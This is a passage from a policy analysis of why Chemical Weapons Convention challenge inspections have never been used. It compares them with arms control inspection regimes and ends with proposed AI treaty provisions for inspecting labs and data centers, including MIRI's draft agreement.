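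Russia has little support left inside the OPCW. In November 2026 it failed for the fourth year in a row to win a seat on the Executive Council, receiving 46 votes and losing to Poland and Estonia, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said that a state that systematically violates the convention cannot oversee it, the Ukrainian news site Bigmir reported. Russia's allies on the Council would struggle to find the votes to stop an inspection. But Russia could still turn the inspectors away and veto any penalty in the UN Security Council. Western governments had already imposed heavy sanctions on it over the war, so they had few new ones left to punish a refusal.

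### Russia's accusations against Ukraine

Russia has also accused Ukraine of using chemical agents, sending the OPCW about 40 notes on the subject in three years, according to a Russian diplomat cited in Sputnik's *俄常驻禁化武组织代表：禁化武组织专家或于2027年访问俄罗斯* (2026). The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported that Russia submitted more material in July 2026. Vladimir Tarabrin, Russia's ambassador to the OPCW, has also alleged that Ukraine has a system for producing toxic substances on its territory, according to Sputnik. No OPCW finding is known to support these accusations, which reach the public mainly through Russian officials and state media.

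If Russia had evidence of production sites in Ukraine, Article IX would let it send inspectors there. Instead, in July 2025, it asked for OPCW experts to visit Russia and examine its evidence. In November 2026, Tarabrin hoped they would come in 2027. He blamed the delay on members that did not want to damage Ukraine's image as the innocent party, and in September he had told the news agency TASS that Western countries were putting heavy pressure on the Secretariat, according to the Russian state news site Vesti.

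Members can put pressure on the Secretariat. Mathews, in another chapter of the book edited by Thakur and Haru, recounts that the United States accused the organisation's first Director-General, José Bustani, of poor management, and that a special session of the parties ended his tenure in April 2002. This does not show that anyone is delaying the visit to Russia, which also requires the two sides to agree on technical and legal arrangements. If Tarabrin is right about the pressure, Russia has a reason to request a challenge inspection, because the Secretariat has to negotiate the terms of a technical assistance visit but must send a challenge inspection team unless the Council stops it within 12 hours.

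The votes would not be a serious obstacle for Russia either. After the November election, Tarabrin complained that states with common military and political interests held more than a third of the Council's seats, or at least 14 of the 41, Vesti reported. A bloc of that size can defeat any proposal that needs a two-thirds majority, and it can keep its own inspection requests from being blocked. But it would need 31 votes to stop a Russian request.

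Russia may distrust the inspectors too much to risk a report that clears Ukraine, or it may lack the evidence it says it has. Its preference for a visit to its own territory fits both explanations. Ukraine has also invited experts to examine evidence it holds and has not asked to inspect Russian sites, so preferring a visit at home does not by itself show that a state's accusation is false.

### Do states spare their friends?

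No government has requested a challenge inspection of either an ally or a rival. Alliances might explain some of this restraint, since a government may depend on an ally's bases, trade or intelligence, and can raise a suspicion in private. But they cannot explain why the United States has not requested an inspection of Iran, or why Ukraine has not requested one of Russia.

Turkey's case shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of alliances. In 2022, members of the medical group International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War called for an investigation into allegations that Turkey, a NATO member, had used chemical weapons against Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq. Turkey denied the allegations. Its NATO allies requested no inspection, as one would expect. But Russia, Iran and Iraq, which are outside NATO and also parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention, are not known to have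 requested one either.

The nuclear record allows a slightly better comparison, because the IAEA's Board has judged several states. In 2004 it dealt with Libya and South Korea, which had both carried out undeclared nuclear work and were cooperating with inspectors. The Board found Libya in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council, although only for information and with praise for its cooperation. It expressed serious concern about South Korea, an American ally whose scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium and separated a little plutonium, but did not find it in non-compliance or report it to the Security Council.

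Critics saw favouritism in the Board's different treatment of Libya and South Korea. Both countries cooperated, so cooperation alone cannot explain the difference. But an impartial Board could also have treated them differently, because Libya had bought equipment for enriching uranium on a large scale and had obtained designs for a nuclear weapon, while South Korea's experiments involved less than a gram of plutonium and a fraction of a gram of enriched uranium.

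## Does an unused inspection right still deter cheating?

A right to inspect might deter cheating even if no one uses it. A government considering making chemical weapons in secret has to allow for the possibility that inspectors will arrive at an undeclared site, and it may drop the plan for that reason. Tucker calls challenge inspections a "safety net", meant to detect secret weapons work and so deter it. John Bolton told the Geneva disarmament conference in 2002 that they served "as a deterrent to would-be violators". If they do deter violations, the absence of requests since 1997 could be a sign of success.

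By 2002 some officials and analysts feared the opposite, that the right would lose its political credibility and stop deterring anyone if states did not use it soon. The United States had accused Iran, Cuba had accused the United States, and no inspection had followed. A government that repeatedly sees accusations lead to no inspection may conclude that it could cheat and be accused without ever being inspected. Tucker's claim about the rising burden of proof concerns the accuser's position, but deterrence depends on what a potential violator believes.

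### When does the threat of inspection work?

Game theorists model the problem as an "inspection game" between a state that may cheat and another that may check. In the simplest version, a state is better off complying if:

chance of inspection × chance of exposure × penalty > gain from cheating

Suppose that a government would gain 10 from cheating and lose 100 if caught, and that the chance of exposure, meaning the chance that inspectors on the site find the violation, is 30 percent. If an inspection were certain, the government would expect to lose 30. The expected loss reaches 10, the gain from cheating, when the chance of an inspection is one in three. If the government thinks the chance is only one in ten, it expects to lose 3 and gain 10, so it cheats.

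The required chance of inspection changes with the other numbers:

| Gain | Penalty | Chance of exposure | Chance of inspection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 30% | 33% |
| 10 | 200 | 30% | 17% |
| 10 | 100 | 60% | 17% |
| 20 | 100 | 30% | 67% |
| 10 | 20 | 30% | Even a certain inspection is not enough |

The last row matters for any treaty whose members cannot agree on punishments. With a penalty of 20, the violator loses 6 on average from an inspection, so more inspections alone will not deter it.

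An inspection right can meet the condition even if it is rarely used. A secret weapons programme usually lasts for years, and an inspection chance of about 4 percent a year adds up to one-third over ten years. The threshold would be higher if the violator gained something every year rather than once.

The formula uses the probability of an inspection if the state cheats, which could in principle be high even though no inspection has ever taken place. If every government were convinced that its rivals would demand an inspection as soon as they grew suspicious, none would cheat and none would need inspecting. But this arrangement is fragile, because when everyone seems to comply, governments have little reason to accept the political damage of requesting an inspection, and a potential violator can work that out.

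### Why zero inspections prove little

A government that considers a weapons programme and decides against it builds no factory and gives other states no reason to accuse it. If ten governments had done this since 1997, the public record would look the same as if none had considered a programme. Even if one of them later opened its archives, historians would have to separate its fear of inspectors from its fear of satellites, defectors and sanctions.

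Governments have publicly accused at least seven parties of breaking the Chemical Weapons Convention: China, Iran, Russia, Sudan, Syria, Ukraine and the United States. None of them has received a challenge inspection. If each had faced a one-third chance of one, the chance that all seven would avoid it would have been about 6 percent. A potential violator could reasonably conclude that its own risk is lower than one-third.

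A government could not conclude from this record that the risk of inspection is zero. If each accused state had a one in ten chance of being inspected, all seven would go uninspected almost half the time. That chance would be enough to deter a government that stood to gain 10 from cheating and had a 30 percent chance of being exposed if inspected, provided the penalty were about 340 instead of 100. The calculation is rough because some of the accusations may be false and the same few governments made several of them. Still, the record rules out only a fairly high chance of inspection, and a low chance can deter cheating if the penalty is severe.

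### Syria after Assad

Syria cheated while other states had the right to request a challenge inspection. Üzümcü (2024), who headed the OPCW when reports of new attacks came in, said that someone should normally have requested one but that no member country was willing. Since Assad's fall in December 2024, inspectors have been able to see some of what his government hid.

Assad's government had declared 26 locations linked to chemical weapons. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), more than 100 others may have been involved. Teams began visiting them in March 2025 and had been to more than 20 by late May 2026. Samples from buried barrels contained chemical warfare agents. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a location in the Aleppo area, and the Syrian army was investigating.

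The largest find came in May 2026, when a team working with the new authorities searched undeclared sites in central Syria and near the northern coast. It found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Fadel Abdulghany of the Syrian Network for Human Rights puts the number of munitions at more than 70. His *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* also lists ingredients for sarin and hexamine, a stabiliser that had helped investigators link Assad's forces to earlier sarin attacks.

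In June, Syria amended its 2013 declaration to add a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions, and two sites where it was storing the new finds. In August, OPCW inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions destroyed in Syria under their supervision since 2014. According to the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), the American representative told the Security Council that the munitions awaiting destruction included bombs like those used at Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and rockets like those used at Ghouta.

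The bombs were empty and belonged to the convention's category three, which covers unfilled munitions and equipment for using chemical weapons, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria begins destroying Assad era chemical weapons* (2026). Syria had therefore kept the means to deliver chemical weapons, but these bombs were not ready to use. The full extent of the deception may never be known. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, does not expect his government ever to produce a completely accurate declaration, according to Flatoff's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026).

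The right to a challenge inspection plainly failed to deter Assad, but it is less clear that it failed because nobody had used it. By 2013 no state had requested an inspection in 16 years, so Assad had good reason to think one unlikely. But the other parts of the condition also favored cheating. Russia could veto UN penalties, and Assad was fighting a civil war that he might lose, which made the weapons unusually valuable to him. If the gain in the example were 40 instead of 10, even a certain inspection would not have stopped him, because the average loss from an inspection is only 30.

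The new finds also suggest that inspectors would have had trouble exposing the violation. By late May, at least four of the more than 20 locations visited, or roughly one in five, looked like places Syria should have declared. Suppose an accuser had picked a site from the same list, with a 20 percent chance of choosing a relevant one, and inspectors had a 30 percent chance of exposing the violation there. The overall chance of exposure would have been 6 percent. With a penalty of 100, Assad's expected penalty would have been 6 even if an inspection had been certain, still less than a gain of 10. Good intelligence could have improved these odds, but Assad's officials could also have moved the evidence, whereas the new government is helping inspectors find it.

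Syria is a poor guide to the convention's other 192 parties. It had a large chemical arsenal when it joined, which it did to avoid American air strikes. Most other parties never had such an arsenal, and a government that joined freely may have had little wish to cheat anyway. The failure to deter Syria shows that the right does not deter every state, but we cannot infer from it how many others the right has deterred.

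The penalty has also ended. On July 9, 2026, the OPCW's Executive Council restored the voting rights that Syria had lost in 2021. The suspension had been the first of its kind, according to Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). Under the original decision, Syria had to declare all its weapons and settle every open question about its declaration before it could vote again. In May, 19 of 26 such questions were still open. But the parties had agreed in November 2025 that the Council could restore the rights based on progress. According to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, the Council did so by consensus, on a proposal that 67 states sponsored.

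The suspension outlasted the government that had used the weapons, so lifting it doesn't show that penalties are short, though a future violator might read it that way. Keeping it in place would have punished officials who were opening Assad's sites to inspectors and given the next government in their position a reason to keep quiet.

### Can the OPCW still carry one out?

Deterrence also requires that inspectors be able to go when a state asks for them. No one has carried out a challenge inspection, so inspectors can learn the procedure only from exercises and other kinds of mission. By 2002, Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States had held practice inspections, some with OPCW staff.

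The OPCW also trains its own people. Its *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), which covers the year to July 2025, reports that 16 people attended a workshop on challenge inspections and investigations of alleged use in December 2024, and 11 took an introductory course in March 2025. In May, 13 inspectors practised both kinds of mission in Slovakia, taking samples in the presence of real chemical warfare agents. The invented case in the Washington workshop needed a team of 30, more people than any one of these courses trained, although inspectors from other courses and earlier years could join it.

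Inspectors may normally serve for no more than seven years, so the inspectorate keeps losing experienced staff. The OPCW says this makes it hard to keep the right mix of specialists. In November 2024 the convention's parties allowed it to rehire former inspectors, which it says has brought a noticeable improvement. The update doesn't give the total number of inspectors, but it reports that 11 new ones completed their initial training during the year.

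Missions in Syria and Ukraine help keep skills alive, since inspectors there take samples, interview witnesses and track evidence under difficult conditions. But they work with the host's agreement, and they get no practice at negotiating a perimeter with officials who want to keep them out or at finishing an inspection within 84 hours. The British-sponsored negotiation course that 18 inspectors took in April 2025 is only a partial substitute.

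Many member states have also neglected simple preparations that the treaty requires. By the end of May 2025, 51 of the 193 parties had not designated a point of entry for inspectors, and 107 had given no information on the radio frequencies inspectors could use. Another 49 either issued visas for a year or less, when the treaty requires at least two years, or had not supplied usable information. The OPCW warned that such gaps could seriously affect its ability to respond promptly. They could also give a suspected state an excuse for delay.

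The most serious threat to readiness is now financial. On November 23, 2026, Sabrina Dallafior told the member states that the OPCW was in a "precarious situation" and lacked a quarter of its €83 million annual budget. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) attributes the shortfall mainly to missing payments from the United States, the largest contributor. Dallafior told staff that the organisation would pause operational activities in December. It might also have to stop destroying munitions in Syria.

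The shortage had been building for some time. In October, Koblentz (2026) warned in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. Only a month earlier, the American representative had told the Security Council that a trust fund covered the expected costs of the OPCW's Syria missions through 2027. The fund evidently does not fully protect those missions from a shortfall in the regular budget.

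The convention's deadlines apply even when the OPCW is short of money, so if a state requested a challenge inspection during the December pause, the Secretariat would still have to assemble a team within hours. In a similar scenario from the 2002 Washington workshop, budget cuts had left most inspectors without routine work and therefore free to go, but paying for the challenge inspection forced the OPCW to cancel more routine visits. A potential violator can follow these money problems in public documents and news reports, and may conclude that both inspection and exposure are less likely. The United States has accused several parties of violations, but its own unpaid contributions would now make it harder for the OPCW to inspect them.

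## Why are some intrusive inspections carried out every year?

Governments that have never requested a challenge inspection have carried out other intrusive inspections for decades. Starting in 1988, American and Soviet officers inspected one another's nuclear missile bases, and the host often learned only hours beforehand which base the inspectors had chosen. These visits continued for 28 years after the Soviet Union dissolved, which suggests that governments don't avoid challenge inspections simply because they dislike having foreigners at sensitive sites.

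### Missile bases under the INF Treaty

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by May 1991 the United States had destroyed 846 of them and the Soviet Union 1,846. Each side declared its missile facilities, and the other side then had 90 days to inspect them all and check the declared numbers.

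After that, each side had an inspection quota. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Short-Notice Inspections* describes the procedure. A team of ten flew to an agreed airport, and its chief waited until they arrived to announce which site they would inspect. The host had nine hours to get the team to the site, so both countries kept military aircraft ready. The team could stay for 24 hours. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by comparison, a suspected state has about five days between warning and entry.

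Each side had a quota of 20 inspections a year for three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for the five after that, or 185 in all. Both sides used all 60 of their inspections in the first three years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*. By June 1994 each had carried out 105, still the maximum allowed. The State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) lists 851 American inspections of all types over 13 years, and 540 by the Soviet Union and its successors. The Americans had more to inspect, because the Soviet side had declared 133 facilities and the United States 31.

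Each side could also station up to 30 inspectors outside one factory, around the clock, for up to 13 years. The Americans went to Votkinsk, a closed Soviet city. The plant there had assembled the SS-20, a banned missile, and still assembled the SS-25, a permitted one that travelled in a similar canister on a similar railcar. One difference was that the SS-25's second stage was 20 centimetres longer. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the Americans could weigh, measure and scan any railcar large and heavy enough to hold a banned missile. Eight times a year they could also pick a canister and look inside. They could patrol the perimeter but not enter the plant.

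Soviet inspectors kept a similar watch at Magna, Utah, outside a plant that had made rocket motors for a banned American missile until 1987. They had much less to look for, because the United States assembled nothing that resembled a banned missile. The United States accepted them for reciprocity.

The SS-25 raised a second problem when the Soviet Union moved it into former SS-20 bases, because a canister there might have hidden a banned SS-20. An SS-25 carried one nuclear warhead and an SS-20 carried three, so they gave off different patterns of neutrons. In 1989 a special American team measured both types to set a benchmark. Later teams took readings from outside the canisters, and if a reading differed from the benchmark by more than 50 percent, the host had to open the canister. Whatever the readings, the inspectors could also choose one canister at random for the host to open.

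The INF Treaty gave neither side a right to inspect undeclared sites on suspicion. But a government that suspected cheating at a declared base could send a team there without saying why. In the National Academies' *A Status Report on INF Inspections*, the head of the American inspection agency said his side could "check and recheck" any site the treaty covered, "for whatever reason".

### START I and New START

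The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), in force from 1994 to 2009, limited long-range nuclear weapons and provided for 12 types of inspection. Three types had annual quotas, which together allowed each side 28 inspections: 15 to check updated declarations, ten to confirm that a missile carried no more warheads than the treaty attributed to it, and three to check that a closed facility had stayed closed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, these inspections were meant to confirm what each side already knew from satellites and declarations.

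The Americans stayed at Votkinsk until December 2009. To persuade the Soviet Union to accept permanent monitoring of its mobile missiles, the United States had agreed to treat its Peacekeeper missile as mobile, although it never deployed the missile that way. This put an American factory under the same kind of monitoring.

START I also allowed inspections based on suspicion. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, a "suspect-site inspection" could check whether a facility was secretly assembling mobile missiles. But the facility had to be on a list the two governments had agreed in advance, which had three sites for each side, according to a summary of the treaty published by the Federation. Each such visit also counted towards the quota of 15, so it used up an ordinary inspection.

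New START, which replaced START I in February 2011, allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Ten could go to bases with deployed weapons and eight to sites with only non-deployed ones. A visit to a deployed base combined two of the older inspections, so the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counts the 18 as equivalent to 28 under START I. The inspections had to cover only 35 sites in Russia, compared with 70 in four former Soviet states under START I. By that count, annual inspections per site doubled from 0.4 to 0.8.

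The United States and Russia each used their full quota of 18 inspections in 2011, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). The second treaty year began in February 2012, and by October the United States had carried out 14 inspections and Russia 12, according to the official *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*. New START had no counterpart to the challenge inspection.

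### Tanks in Europe and nuclear sites elsewhere

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which NATO and Warsaw Pact states signed in 1990, limited tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. Each country had to accept a yearly quota of inspections, based on how many military units and storage sites it declared as "objects of verification". Once the agreed reductions were complete, the quota was 15 percent of these objects, so a country with 200 of them had to accept up to 30 inspections a year.

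This treaty also allowed challenge inspections, under a separate, smaller quota. A party could ask to inspect an area of up to 65 square kilometres that the other side had not declared. The host could refuse, but had to give reasonable assurance that the area held no weapons limited by the treaty. It is unclear how often governments used this right, or the suspect-site inspections under START I.

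The IAEA's Additional Protocol gives inspectors what the Agency calls complementary access. They can go to any place on a nuclear site to check that it holds no undeclared material, and they can take environmental samples at other locations that the Agency names. The Agency normally gives 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if its inspectors are already at the site for other work. If the Agency has a question about a state's declaration, it normally asks for an explanation before it asks for access.

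Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that the IAEA investigates suspect sites much more often under Additional Protocols than under its older agreements, and attributes this to a much lower political bar. The IAEA therefore uses complementary access often but has almost never used special inspections, although both can take inspectors beyond the places they routinely visit. The comparison is imperfect because states with something to hide may decline an Additional Protocol, and because complementary access often takes inspectors to sites that the state itself has declared.

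### What the working inspections have in common

| Inspection | Annual limit for each side | Where | Reason needed | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF short-notice | 20, later 15 and 10 | Declared missile sites | None | Full quota in the first six years |
| START I | 28 | Declared sites and three listed suspect sites | None for most types | Carried out for 15 years |
| New START | 18 | Declared sites | None | Full quota in 2011, none after March 2020 |
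| Conventional forces in Europe | 15% of the host's declared units and sites | Declared sites | None | Carried out regularly from 1992 |
| IAEA complementary access | No fixed number | Nuclear sites and other places the IAEA names | A check or an open question | Frequent |
| CWC challenge inspection | No limit | Any site | A suspected violation | Never |

When governments have an annual quota of inspections, a request reveals little about whether the requesting government suspects a violation. If the United States can inspect 18 times a year and always does, Russia cannot tell whether a particular visit follows a tip from a spy or a routine schedule. A quota also discourages waiting, because a government loses any inspections it doesn't use that year. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets no limit on challenge inspections, so a government can wait for a stronger case without losing any inspections.

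Reciprocity made the visits easier to defend at home, since each government that admitted inspectors was sending its own. It also affected the timing of inspections. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Rose Gottemoeller, then the State Department's acting arms control chief, told reporters in 2012 that when Russia declared an inspection, the United States would declare one within about a day.

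Regular visits gave the hosts practice too. In early 1988, before the first INF inspection, the United States selected and trained escort teams and rehearsed with mock inspections. Kenneth Myers, director of the agency responsible for the American inspectors, described similar preparations to the Senate before New START took effect. A staff member explained in F. E. Warren Air Force Base's *Russians are coming to inspect* that 18 inspections a year at the Wyoming missile base meant "one about every three weeks". Staff who expect that many visits know which documents to lock away and which doors to open. A chemical plant that received the first-ever challenge inspection would have to learn all this within five days.

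Both countries also had permanent agencies to run the inspections. An agency with trained inspectors, aircraft and an annual quota is likely to use the quota, if only to justify its budget. A foreign ministry that might request a challenge inspection has no annual quota to use.

The three nuclear treaties mostly involve the same two governments, so they are weaker evidence than three separate successes would be. The shared features also came together, so it is hard to tell which mattered most. Complementary access helps narrow them down a little. The IAEA uses it often, even though it has no quota and the inspected state cannot send inspectors of its own in return, so quotas and reciprocity cannot be essential. But like all the regular inspections under the other treaties, complementary access can take place without anyone accusing the host of a violation.

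### Counting treaty provisions

Two analyses from 2026 look for patterns across a larger group of treaties. Both use a dataset from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden that covers 31 arms control agreements. The analyses came out of a two-day research sprint in April, where about 60 people worked with the data.

*Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) sorts 99 verification mechanisms by who carries them out. In agreements between two parties, the parties' own inspectors carry out 58 of the 61 mechanisms, or 95 percent. In agreements with more members, that share falls to 53 percent, and international bodies carry out the rest. These bodies run only 21 percent of all the mechanisms, but nine of the 13 meant for challenges. The team concludes that institutional credibility matters when inspections are adversarial, and recommends an international inspectorate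 for AI in the long term.

This pattern helps explain why challenge rights look so neglected. They occur mostly in treaties with many members, where an accuser has to consider dozens of other governments and an inspected state can look for allies among them. In a treaty between two rivals, the accuser has no other governments to persuade and cannot lose a vote. But the figures show only who would carry out a challenge inspection, not who has to request it.

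*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) gives each agreement a verification score from 0 to 100. The score combines the number of mechanisms, the depth of access, how automatically an inspection starts, how much of a weapon's life the checks cover, how independent the inspectors are, and provisions for national technical means. The first two count most. START I scores 58.69, New START 56.84, the INF Treaty 53.74 and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran 48.82. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, scores 18.82.

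More dangerous weapons tend to have stronger verification, by about 14 points on average, but there are many exceptions. The team attributes the high scores of the American treaties with Moscow to political symmetry, meaning that both sides had the same incentive and ability to demand strict checks. This explanation is plausible, but a score cannot establish it. The result also depends on the weights the team chose, and START I scores higher because it has many separate types of inspection.

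The more serious limitation in explaining why inspections go unused is that both analyses measure what treaties provide for, not what governments do. New START's provisions were the same in 2021, when neither side carried out an inspection, as in 2011, when both sides used their full quota. The Chemical Weapons Convention likewise gets credit for a challenge right that no state has used.

### Why governments accept some inspections and reject others

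In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offer a more general explanation of which inspections governments accept. Access that shows whether a country is complying can also reveal that country's weaknesses to a rival. They argue that this trade-off limits which treaties are possible, because inspections must reveal enough to expose cheating but not so much that the other side could exploit what it learns.

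Their model has one state that might rearm in secret and another that monitors it. Leaving aside the discounting of future payoffs, the first state will comply if:

(chance that arming succeeds + chance that it fails but monitors detect it) × value of the deal ≥ chance that arming succeeds × gain from the new weapons − cost of trying

The left side includes successful attempts because the new weapons would become known and end the deal. Suppose that a secret attempt has a 10 percent chance of success in each round, that the deal is worth 10, that the new weapons would bring a gain of 50, and that trying costs 1. The right side is then 10 percent of 50, minus 1, or 4. The left side reaches 4 only if monitors have at least a one in three chance of detecting a failed attempt.

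A second condition limits how much inspections can reveal. If they reveal too much, the monitoring state may do better by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the agreement. If that happened only when access was deep enough to give a 50 percent chance of detection, any chance of detection between 33 and 50 percent could support a treaty. If it happened at 20 percent, no level of access would work, even though both sides would gain from an agreement.

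The INF negotiations show how governments can come to accept intrusive inspections. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". American officials later concluded that they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors could have learned about stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. The final treaty instead allowed visits to declared sites and the use of sensors that could distinguish a banned missile from a permitted one without revealing the permitted one's design. The Soviet leadership also came to believe that its generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

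At the other extreme, inspectors looking for forbidden weapons in Iraq in the 1990s needed to search Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the security office that both hid his weapons programmes and protected his life. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed the inspections because of the danger to Saddam, and that American officials mistook the obstruction for a sign of hidden weapons.

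This reasoning risks being circular, since any trade-off looks mild once governments have signed a treaty. Coe and Vaynman reduce that risk by using records of what officials thought during the negotiations. More importantly for this subject, their theory concerns which agreements governments make, not which rights they use afterwards. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention accepted challenge inspections. The trade-off can explain why a government might fear a counter-request at its own sites, but not why it wouldn't request an inspection of a country it had already publicly accused.

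The theory helps explain why the regular inspections stayed within narrow limits. An inspector who counts warheads on a declared missile learns little else, whereas one who can enter any building might learn almost anything. AI is a harder case, according to Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026), because a single cluster of chips may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes at once. A monitor who checks how much compute a training run used could also learn how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power.

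### When the routine stops

Routine inspections also depend on political relations. New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. On August 8, 2022, Russia announced that it was suspending inspections of its sites, citing travel restrictions, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New START Treaty*. Russia objected to admitting American inspectors while its own had trouble travelling, so it used reciprocity, which had kept the inspections going, as an argument against them.

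In February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty. The United States responded with countermeasures, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists the INF Treaty and the conventional forces treaty, which Russia had suspended in 2007, among the agreements already abandoned by then.

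Inspection rights can also expire while a treaty remains in force. The INF inspections ended on schedule in May 2001, although the ban on the missiles had no end date. When the United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile, neither country had been able to send INF inspectors for 13 years. Even the old quota inspections might not have settled the charge, because they covered only declared sites and a new missile could have been elsewhere.

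Quotas therefore worked best between governments that were rivals but still wanted the treaty. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States and Russia had more reason to inspect each other's missile bases than in 2011, but neither was able to.

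## What treaty rights to inspect AI labs and data centers have been proposed?

As of December 2026, no treaty in force gives a government or an international body the right to inspect an AI lab or a data center. The European Union's powers over AI companies come from its own legislation. Researchers have written proposals detailed enough to compare with the arms control treaties, and two are draft treaties that each include an article on challenge inspections.

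### A draft agreement led by the United States and China

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American nonprofit that studies the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task. It expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. In November 2025 its governance team published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), that would postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades. The treaty proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit how much compute anyone may use to train a model.

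The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10²² FLOP. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times the upper limit. The draft also requires owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (Nvidia data center chips) in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and about two years to reach the upper one.

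Inspection of declared facilities would be continuous. Inspectors could work on site, install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and heat, and rerun some of the declared computing jobs to see whether the results matched. No training run above the lower threshold could start until an American and a Chinese inspector had both approved it in writing at the facility. If the coalition's technical body could not determine what a facility's chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. The burden of proof would therefore fall on the operator, and no government would have to accuse anyone.

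Challenge inspections are for suspected sites, including undeclared ones, which may be hard to identify. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to find clusters of 10,000 chips fairly easily, but think clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. By their figures, a hidden cluster of 100 H100s could reach the upper threshold in about 117 days.

Any party may request a challenge inspection. The coalition's Executive Council may also propose one after the technical body has analysed intelligence and tips, so an inspection could begin without a formal accusation by a government. In either case, the Council must approve the inspection by consensus. The Council would at first consist of the United States and China, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft says that other members might never join.

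The draft does not bar a Council member from voting on an inspection of its own territory, so the United States could veto an inspection in California and China could veto one in Shenzhen. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, the accused state has no vote. The draft's right to a challenge inspection would mainly bind other countries. To check on each other, the United States and China would have to rely on continuous inspection of declared sites and on their own intelligence.

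Once the Council approved an inspection, the host would have to give access within 24 hours, about a fifth of the time a state has under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Meanwhile, officials from a party could watch the site and search the people and vehicles leaving it. The host and the requesting party would both have to approve the inspectors, which could give the host another way to delay, although the technical body would keep lists of approved inspectors to prevent this. Each party would have to accept no more than 20 challenge inspections a year. The missile treaties had similar quotas, but those inspections needed no reason, whereas each challenge inspection would need evidence and the Council's consent.

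The evidence must be "credible information about dangerous AI activities". The draft does not define "credible", but it defines dangerous activities as those that substantially increase the risk of someone creating superintelligence. Its whistleblower provisions give examples such as concealed chips, undeclared data centers and false declarations. Unauthorised development that exceeds the training limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, so an accuser would not have to prove intent. But the accuser would have to persuade every Council member before the inspection, whereas under the Chemical Weapons Convention an inspection goes ahead unless members vote to block it.

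The draft could also revive an old dispute over whether states must consult before requesting an inspection. Its Article X lets parties request an inspection without mentioning any earlier step. Article XI gives an accused party 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain itself, after which the accuser may request a challenge inspection if the matter remains unresolved. A suspected state could argue from Article XI that its accuser must consult first, as China, Iran and Russia have argued about the Chemical Weapons Convention.

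The draft agreement's rules on force are looser than its rules on inspection. A party with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks and military strikes, without the Council's prior approval. Scher and colleagues intend these as a last resort, and the Council would review them afterwards. The draft's examples of steps to try first include sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, but not an inspection. A government that failed to get consensus for an inspection could still bomb the site and argue that the agreement allowed it.

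In their commentary, Scher and colleagues call challenge inspections "a critical function" and name the Chemical Weapons Convention as their model. They do not mention that no state has ever requested a challenge inspection under that convention.

### Protection for whistleblowers

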